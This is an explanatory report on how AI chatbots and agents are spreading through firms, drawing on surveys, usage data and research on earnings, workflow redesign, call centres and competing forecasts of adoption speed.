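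The two economists compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who didn't, before and after ChatGPT came out. Two years later, they found no effect on earnings or recorded hours, and ruled out an average effect larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who said they saved a lot of time. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or shed more people than others. Jobs for young people in these occupations declined in Denmark, as they had in the United States, but the employers that adopted chatbots did not cause the decline.

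Work itself changed more. Among chatbot users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 8% had taken on entirely new tasks where the employer had done nothing to promote chatbots, and about 17% where it had. These included checking AI output and writing rules for its use. Employers' own efforts also made a large difference to use:

| | No employer support | Encouragement, company chatbot and training |
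|---|---|---|
| Have used a chatbot at work | about 40% | 93% |
| Use one every day | about 7% | 28% |

The first version of the study, from 2025, was titled *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*. The 2026 version keeps the finding on pay and hours but puts more weight on the reorganisation, which Humlum and Vestergaard compare to the bottom of a J-curve. That reading is possible, but the numbers would look the same if chatbots were only modestly useful. In one early sign of change, chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', though they were too few to shift the average.

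The records end in December 2024 and cover chatbots, which mostly answer questions. An agent that completes a whole task could free up larger blocks of time, which an employer can cut or reassign more easily than ten minutes here and there.

### What redesign costs the people who do the work

Workers pay part of the cost of a redesign. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026), in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company a year after it began promoting AI tools. They found five kinds of strain:

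- anxiety about answering for code that an AI tool wrote
- a weaker sense of being a skilled craftsperson
- less meaning and satisfaction in the work
- a heavier mental load, much of it from checking
- distress about an uncertain future

Few of the interviewees opposed AI. Both heavy and light users felt the strain, and the company made it worse by expecting staff to judge their own use against an "AI maturity model" while leaving the rules on AI use unclear. Interviews at one company cannot show how common these problems are, but they do point to some that a manager could reduce at little expense. The three researchers suggest counting the checking of AI output as real work and not setting individual targets for AI use.

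This fits what plant managers told the Census Bureau. Only 9% named employees' attitudes as a barrier to AI, while 43% named cost and 28% had trouble finding a use for it. So workers rarely stop a redesign, though they may be tired and worried as they carry it out.

Job losses have been less common than people expect. According to *Census Bureau's 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption*, most firms that adopted AI, robots or other new equipment or software said their number of workers had not changed. Among firms that adopted robots, 9.5% said the number had risen and 8.1% said it had fallen. These figures are self-reported and cover 2020 to 2022, before AI agents.

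Redesign also takes managers' time and reduces their authority. The distributor's sales manager has spent years approving every quote and may see the new rule as a demotion. The firm has to persuade the manager, reassign the clerks and deal with customers who receive wrong prices, all while continuing to serve its other customers. MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* quotes McElheran as saying that "AI isn't plug-and-play".

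### Trying a new workflow is cheaper than building a factory

Agents may spread faster than the comparison with electrification suggests. Johnston and colleagues argue that factories had to rebuild plants and replace long-lasting equipment, whereas firms can experiment with agents at relatively low cost. The distributor could let the agent send small quotes at one of its 40 branches for a month, compare the results and return to its old process if they are bad.

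The argument comes with usage data from Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work. Most of the research team works for OpenAI, and two of the outside academics were its paid contractors. The researchers found that OpenAI staff changed how they worked within months. In January 2026, the company's legal and recruiting teams did almost all of their AI work in ChatGPT, measured by the amount of text the tools produced. Codex's share rose to about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month, helped by training sessions.

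OpenAI's staff also organise work around agents more than other users do. In one week of June 2026, nearly 29% of them ran five or more agents at once at some point, and about 11% never ran more than one. Among Codex users at other organisations, 67% never ran more than one. Almost all users at OpenAI used "skills", which are reusable written instructions for a recurring job, compared with 30% at other organisations. A skill does for an agent some of what a fixture does for a robot, but anyone can write one in an afternoon and copy it for free.

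None of these figures measures finished work. The median member of OpenAI's legal staff generated 13 times as much text with the tools in June 2026 as in November 2025, but surely did not do 13 times as much legal work. Changing how people work is also unusually easy at OpenAI, which sets no limits on AI use and whose staff know the tools very well. Johnston and colleagues say that the company is not representative, and they take the gap between it and everyone else as a sign that adoption depends on more than the model. Access to files, managers' expectations and arrangements for review also matter.

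Cheap experiments help a firm find a better workflow sooner, but the firm still has to adopt it. The distributor may learn in a month that small quotes need no approval, then spend a year getting 40 branch managers to accept the change.

### Firms with no old workflow

A new firm can skip the redesign. It has no clerks to reassign and no manager used to approving every quote, much as an owner building a first factory in the 1920s had no shafts to remove. The closest thing to evidence comes from McElheran and colleagues, who found that losses from AI fell mostly on older plants. When they let the effect vary with a firm's age, the estimate for the youngest firms became positive. Young firms that aimed to grow by entering new markets did particularly well. These findings cover only manufacturing and the AI of 2017 to 2021.

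There is still little evidence on firms built around AI agents from the start. OpenAI is the closest well-documented case, but it existed for years before agents did. A firm with three founders and a hundred agents might produce far more per person than an established rival, but nobody has yet followed a group of such firms for long enough to see how many fail.

Even if they are much more productive, new firms need time to take over a market. A firm that starts with 2% of its market needs almost ten years to reach half of it if it grows by 40% a year, and a little under five if it doubles every year. It has to win customers who already trust someone else, and it lacks the old records that an established firm can use to test an agent. A new firm selling software could grow that quickly, but a new plumbing distributor would also need warehouses, trucks and credit from its suppliers, which agents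 don't provide.

Older firms can get some of this advantage by introducing the technology at new sites. Manufacturers opened electric plants while their steam-powered ones were still running. The distributor could similarly open its next branch with the agent sending quotes from the first day, and leave the other 40 branches as they are until their managers ask for the same setup.

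## How fast AI is spreading through firms

American firms have adopted AI much faster than they adopted robots, but most use it for only a small part of their work. In late 2026 about a quarter of American businesses used AI, and about one employee in six used it every day. In a worldwide survey, just over a third of respondents said AI had increased their organisation's profit at all. One would expect this of a technology that costs little to start using and much more to build into a firm's work. Forecasters disagree about how far better agents will reduce the cost of integration.

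### Who counts as a user

The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. In the latest results, 25.0% said they had, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune article on Goldman Sachs's regular review of AI adoption. Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%.

Under this definition, a firm where one employee asks a chatbot to draft an advert counts the same as a firm that has reorganised its order handling around AI. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Yu and colleagues note that the last survey with the old wording put the share of firms using AI at 10%. Within about three months, the new wording put it at 18%. So about two-fifths of the firms that said yes to the new question would probably have said no to the old one.

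The survey goes to about 1.2 million businesses, but few reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) uses answers to the Bureau's more detailed questions on AI from about 117,000 businesses, a response rate of around 10%. The businesses that reply may differ from the rest in ways that weighting doesn't correct.

The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of firms. The 2026 figures below come from Gallup's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence*, the 2025 figures from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*, and the 2023 figure from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

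| Employees who use AI at work | 2023 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 21% | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | | 10% | 16% |

In the past year the share of people who use AI daily grew by 60%, while the share who use it at all grew by less than 20%. Most of the recent change is therefore in how often people use it.

The benefits are concentrated too. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026, found that 45% of workers used AI for work at least once a month. Only 9% said it saved them eight or more hours a week, but those workers accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. The hours saved are people's own estimates, which can be far off.

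The share of employees who use AI is higher than the share of firms that do, partly because large firms are more likely to use it. In the Census data for the winter of 2025–26, 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers. Some employees also use AI without their employer having decided to adopt it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function.

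Tinkoff and colleagues at McKinsey give the highest figure, with nearly nine in ten respondents reporting regular use of AI in at least one business function. They surveyed 1,719 people in 97 countries, 36% of whom worked for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue. A survey that leans towards large organisations naturally shows wider use than one that includes every small business.

### Large firms and small ones

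AI use varies much less with firm size than robot use does. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that in the spring, AI was used by 37% of firms with at least 250 employees, 32% of those with 100 to 249, and fewer than 20% of those with four or fewer. The largest firms were about twice as likely as the smallest to use it. For robots, the ratio was about 27 to one, but the top group in that survey had at least 25,000 employees, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between robots and AI.

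A low fixed cost would explain the narrow gap. A four-person firm can subscribe to a chatbot and use it the same day, without an integrator or a work cell. But small firms seem to make little progress after that. Between December 2025 and May 2026, AI use rose among firms with at least 20 employees and did not change significantly among smaller ones. In December, Lichtenberg reported that growth had slowed among businesses with fewer than ten employees, while more than half of those with over 250 expected to be using AI within six months.

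Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%), while production, distribution and purchasing were among the least common. An employee can get a useful advert from a chatbot that has almost no information about the firm, but an AI system needs access to the firm's records and permission to spend its money before it can order stock.

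### Chat assistants and agents

Surveys that ask only about "AI" count chat assistants, which answer workers' questions, together with agents, which act on the firm's own systems and take far more work to set up.

In McKinsey's survey, 47% of respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots, and about 20% said the same of AI agents and of coding agents. Those figures overstate how much work agents do, because an organisation counts even if it uses them in only one department. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked about each business function separately, no more than 12% of respondents reported scaling agents in any one of them. The share was much higher for software engineering at technology companies, at 31%.

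Johnston and colleagues used OpenAI's usage records to study people with business accounts who had used ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's agent, in the previous four weeks. By June 2026, 17.3% of them had used Codex, compared with fewer than 1% of people with personal accounts. Yet Codex produced 63.3% of the text that the business users generated. On these figures, the average Codex user generated about ten times as much text with Codex as the average business user did with ChatGPT.

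Much of that text is code or notes an agent writes to itself, so Codex users did not necessarily get ten times as much done. The products also overlap, since about 22% of ChatGPT exchanges involved an outside tool, such as a web search. But agent use is clearly growing quickly from a small base. The number of weekly Codex users rose more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, with the fastest growth among people who were not software developers.

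### Which organisations bought ChatGPT, and who used it

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's records from January 2024 to March 2026 to study customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that organisations buy and manage for their staff. Software rather than people sorted the messages by topic. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI, and the other two were its paid contractors.

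To show which kinds of companies adopted early, the table compares the median American listed company that had bought the product with the median one that had not, using 2024 figures.

| | Bought ChatGPT Enterprise | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $2.3 billion | $210 million |
| Employees | 2,934 | 424 |
| Research and development | $113 million | $10 million |

A company in the top 5% of its industry by revenue was about 11 percentage points more likely to buy than smaller companies in the same industry. Some companies counted as non-buyers surely use a rival's product, so the true difference between AI users and others could be larger or smaller.

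Early buyers had also spent more per employee in earlier years on general and administrative costs, which economists use as a rough measure of investment in management and procedures. One would expect this if AI mainly benefits firms that already know how to reorganise. However, when the team left out technology and research-heavy industries, the estimate fell by half and was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the link may reflect the presence of software companies more than good management.

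Staff at every level used the product. Six months after the average organisation adopted it, managers and directors made up about 24% of weekly users, senior specialists 14%, executives 10% and early-career staff 7%. Engineers and other technical staff made up only 11%. Early-career workers used it most heavily, sending eight or nine more messages a week than the average user in the same organisation.

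These figures don't show how many employees never logged in. The researchers knew the job titles of many users but not how many people the organisation employed in each kind of job, so a company with 30 users spread over every department would look the same as one where everybody used ChatGPT. They did find that larger companies were more likely to buy it but had fewer weekly users per employee once they had.

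ChatGPT Enterprise customers generated about seven times as much text in March 2026 as in June 2025. Organisations that were already customers in June 2025 generated about four times as much, which accounts for roughly half of the growth. New customers account for the rest.

### What customers pay

Spending shows how heavily AI is used better than a yes-or-no survey does, because heavy users pay more. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

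That is about six times the value of the industrial robots installed worldwide each year, by the IFR's figures. If the arm is still a third of the total cost, the figure is about twice what factories spend on robots and everything around them.

But AI revenue can grow a great deal without AI reaching many firms. Someone who used agents as heavily as the median OpenAI researcher, at $2,400 a day, would cost $600,000 over 250 working days at list prices. About 167,000 such people would account for the whole $100 billion. Actual revenue is spread far more widely, since customers include many millions of people on cheap subscriptions and some of the money comes from households. Still, a good part of it probably comes from programmers, whose work is unusually easy to check.

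Heavy users do notice the price. One in five of McKinsey's respondents said that running costs had limited their organisation's use of AI.

### Profit

The share of McKinsey's respondents using AI at scale across their organisation rose from 38% in 2025 to 44% in 2026. The share who credited AI with at least some effect on operating profit was 37% in 2026, about the same as in 2025.

AI's effect on profit could grow while the share of respondents reporting one stayed at 37%. A company where AI's contribution rose from 1% of profit to 4%, for example, would answer yes in both years. Tinkoff and colleagues also count "high performers", respondents who say AI provides at least 5% of profit and significant value. Their share was also flat, at about 6%, so it is unlikely that large gains were building up among the 37%.

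Several things could keep profits from rising as firms use more AI. Firms may be in the early dip of a J-curve, when they pay to reorganise before they benefit. Competition could also pass the gains to customers. If every distributor can prepare quotes more cheaply, builders will get lower prices and no distributor will earn much more. The gains may also be small, as many firms seem to have changed little about how they work. In May 2026, Gallup found that 65% of employees at organisations with AI said it had helped their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there.

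Companies that profit from AI seem more likely to have redesigned their workflows. Nearly three-quarters of McKinsey's high performers said they had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the survey had only 92 high performers, who were describing their own organisations, and a company already making money from AI has more reason to reorganise around it.

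### Call centres

Call-centre work is a good candidate for a job that agents could take over with little integration, because it already happens by phone and computer, many questions recur, and companies keep records of how staff answered them. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, recalls that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said customer support would be "totally gone". The software company Salesforce said in September 2025 that it had cut 4,000 of its 9,000 support jobs and that AI agents now shared the work with the remaining 5,000.

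Worldwide, call center employment has fallen much less. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, puts it 5.3% below its peak in December 2023. In Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. It is small enough that many employers could have made the cuts by not replacing people who left.

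Outsourcing employment is still growing in the Philippines, the largest call-centre employer. The industry employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The industry association's count of workers had nearly doubled since 2016, growing by an average of about 8% a year. It rose by about 60,000, or roughly 3%, in 2025, so growth may be slowing. The count also includes outsourced office and IT workers, so it doesn't measure call-centre employment alone.

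In *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, Rogelberg (2026) reports an explanation from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, who suggests that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, from the nineteenth-century observation that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

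A 2023 study of more than 5,000 support workers found that an AI assistant raised their output per hour by 14% on average. With that gain, a centre handling the same number of calls would need about 12% fewer workers. For Slok's explanation to hold, calls would have to rise by 14% to keep everyone employed. Customers are unlikely to ring their bank more often because calls cost the bank less, though a company might start offering phone support that it could not afford before. Call-centre employment is falling worldwide, so extra demand has not fully made up for whatever is reducing the number of jobs.

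Moving jobs abroad explains the combination better. Call-centre workers in the Philippines earn about $243 to $1,948 a month, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Rogelberg that AI can make labour easier to trade between countries by making language easier to trade. A company could then move jobs from Ohio to Manila and use AI in both places, which would lower employment in rich countries and raise it in the Philippines. The published figures cannot separate the effects of moving jobs from the effects of automating them.

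Customer service jobs are a long way from being "totally gone." AI can answer common questions and pass the rest to people, just as an attendant handles the exceptions in a robot cell. Benjamin Shestakofsky, a sociologist at Cornell, doubts that AI can handle complicated questions yet. He also expects some companies to keep people on the phone because customers like talking to a person.

### Compared with cobots

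Rethink Robotics launched its Baxter robot in September 2012. Six years later, Universal Robots, the market leader, had sold 25,000 arms worldwide. If each had gone to a different American firm, about 0.5% of American firms would have owned one. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and four years later 25% of American businesses used AI, about fifty times that 0.5%.

Several differences in measurement make the gap look bigger than it is:

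- A firm with a cobot has spent tens of thousands of dollars and fitted the arm to a job. A firm can count as an AI user because of one employee's free account.
- Most firms have nothing for a robot arm to do, while nearly every firm writes emails.
- Cobot statistics count machines, and one buyer may own a hundred. AI surveys count firms or people, however much they use it.
- Firms had used other kinds of AI for years before ChatGPT, whereas cobots started from almost nothing.

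AI and robot use are easier to compare among factories alone. About 23% of the plants that McElheran and colleagues studied used some AI in 2021, and 11.1% of American plants had robots in 2019. Both surveys lean towards larger plants. The AI share was about twice the robot share, although the AI was older software for tasks such as forecasting and inspection.

A stricter definition of AI use also narrows the gap between AI and cobots. Yu and colleagues judged from annual reports that 5% of the largest listed American companies used AI in production or more deeply in 2022 and 21% did in 2025, roughly a fourfold increase in three years. Annual cobot installations grew fivefold in six years, from 2017 to 2023. By this comparison, AI is spreading about twice as fast. Technology companies account for two-thirds of the companies using AI this deeply.

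### Two forecasts

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to take decades to change the economy. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and firms. Methods can improve in months, but they think the later stages can move only as fast as people, organisations and laws can change. They compare AI with electricity. They also argue that a large number of chatbot users means little if each uses one for only a small part of the working week.

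Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected AI to spread much faster. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he thought it plausible that by 2027 AI companies would have a "drop-in remote worker", an agent that joins a company like a new employee, uses the same software and messaging, and completes weeks-long projects on its own.

| Cost | Narayanan and Kapoor | Aschenbrenner |
|---|---|---|
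| Integration | Each industry needs its own products, which take time to build and fit | The agent uses the firm's existing software, as a person does |
| Checking | Unreliable AI spreads slowly wherever mistakes are costly | The agent is good enough to work alone for long periods |
| Redesign | Firms have to reorganise, which took decades with electricity | The agent takes a remote worker's place, so the firm can start without reorganising |

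The slow integration of AI so far is consistent with both forecasts. Aschenbrenner accepted that fitting chatbots and early agents into firms would take a lot of tedious work. He expected much better agents to arrive before firms finished that work, so the economic gains would come in a jump. His forecast therefore depends mainly on whether newer agents take less work to integrate than older ones, and only partly on how many firms use AI today.

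The evidence on integration so far leans towards Narayanan and Kapoor. Small firms have the most to gain from agents that can integrate themselves into a business, but they are falling behind large firms in using agents at scale, and AI companies are still hiring engineers to install their products. The rapid growth of Codex among non-developers points the other way, since many of them presumably started using it without an engineer's help.

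The need to check agents' work also still holds them back. Without help, OpenAI's agents complete fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them, though that share doubled between March and October. Among American firms that used AI last winter, 66% used it only to help people do their tasks and not to replace any. If success rates keep doubling every seven months or so, checking could quickly become less of an obstacle for work that a computer can test.

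The two forecasts may both be partly right about redesign. A firm could start using a drop-in worker without changing anything else, but it would get only some of the gain until it reorganised, as factories did with electric motors.

Narayanan and Kapoor's "decades" refers to deep changes in how people work. The figures for profit, redesign and the number of functions that use AI are closer to measuring those changes than the share of businesses that use it. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 19.8% in early May 2026 to 25.0% about seven months later. At that pace, three-quarters would use it by about 2032, which makes "decades" look too slow for adoption measured this way.

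### How good the forecasts have been

Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in October 2026 and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little from AI. The general public and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, were furthest off. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

The best-known forecasting errors were underestimates of capability and revenue. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the two companies passed that by July. Revenue depends on how much customers use AI, so the revenue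 error is evidence that AI is spreading faster than expected. The FrontierMath result is almost no evidence of this, because a model can solve a mathematics problem without any firm having to reorganise.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast looks fairly accurate. In 2024 he estimated, by what he described as naive extrapolation, that a single big technology company could reach $100 billion a year in AI revenue by mid-2026. Two companies together reached that figure at about that time.

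Firms' forecasts of their own AI use have gone from too high to too low. A US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, summarised by TechInformed, compares the forecasts firms gave the Census Bureau with the use they reported six months later. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to use AI within six months, and the Federal Reserve (2026) found that adoption matched that figure by the end of June. The latest share, 25.0%, is 2.3 percentage points above what firms predicted six months earlier, and they now expect 28.2% by the middle of 2027.

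The research firm Gartner forecast in June 2025 that over 40% of AI agent projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027, PPC Land reports. It cited rising costs, unclear business value and weak risk controls. The speed of adoption is hard to judge from this forecast, because agents could be spreading quickly even if it comes true. For example, a firm that starts ten projects and cancels four still has six.

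Managers have expected AI to cut jobs sooner than it has. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents at organisations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. A year later, only 14% reported that it had. The Census Bureau's figure for AI-related cuts is lower, at 2% of firms, partly because its survey includes many small ones. Over the same years, forecasters underestimated AI's abilities and sales.

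Goldman's economists estimate that AI could displace one in 11 workers (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). They also found that companies have historically waited for downturns to make layoffs from automation, which suggests the cuts may only be delayed. A recession gives a firm a reason to reorganise that it lacks while business is good, much as a worn-out steam plant gave its owner a reason to build an electric one. However, 39% of McKinsey's respondents now predict that AI will shrink their workforce in the coming year.
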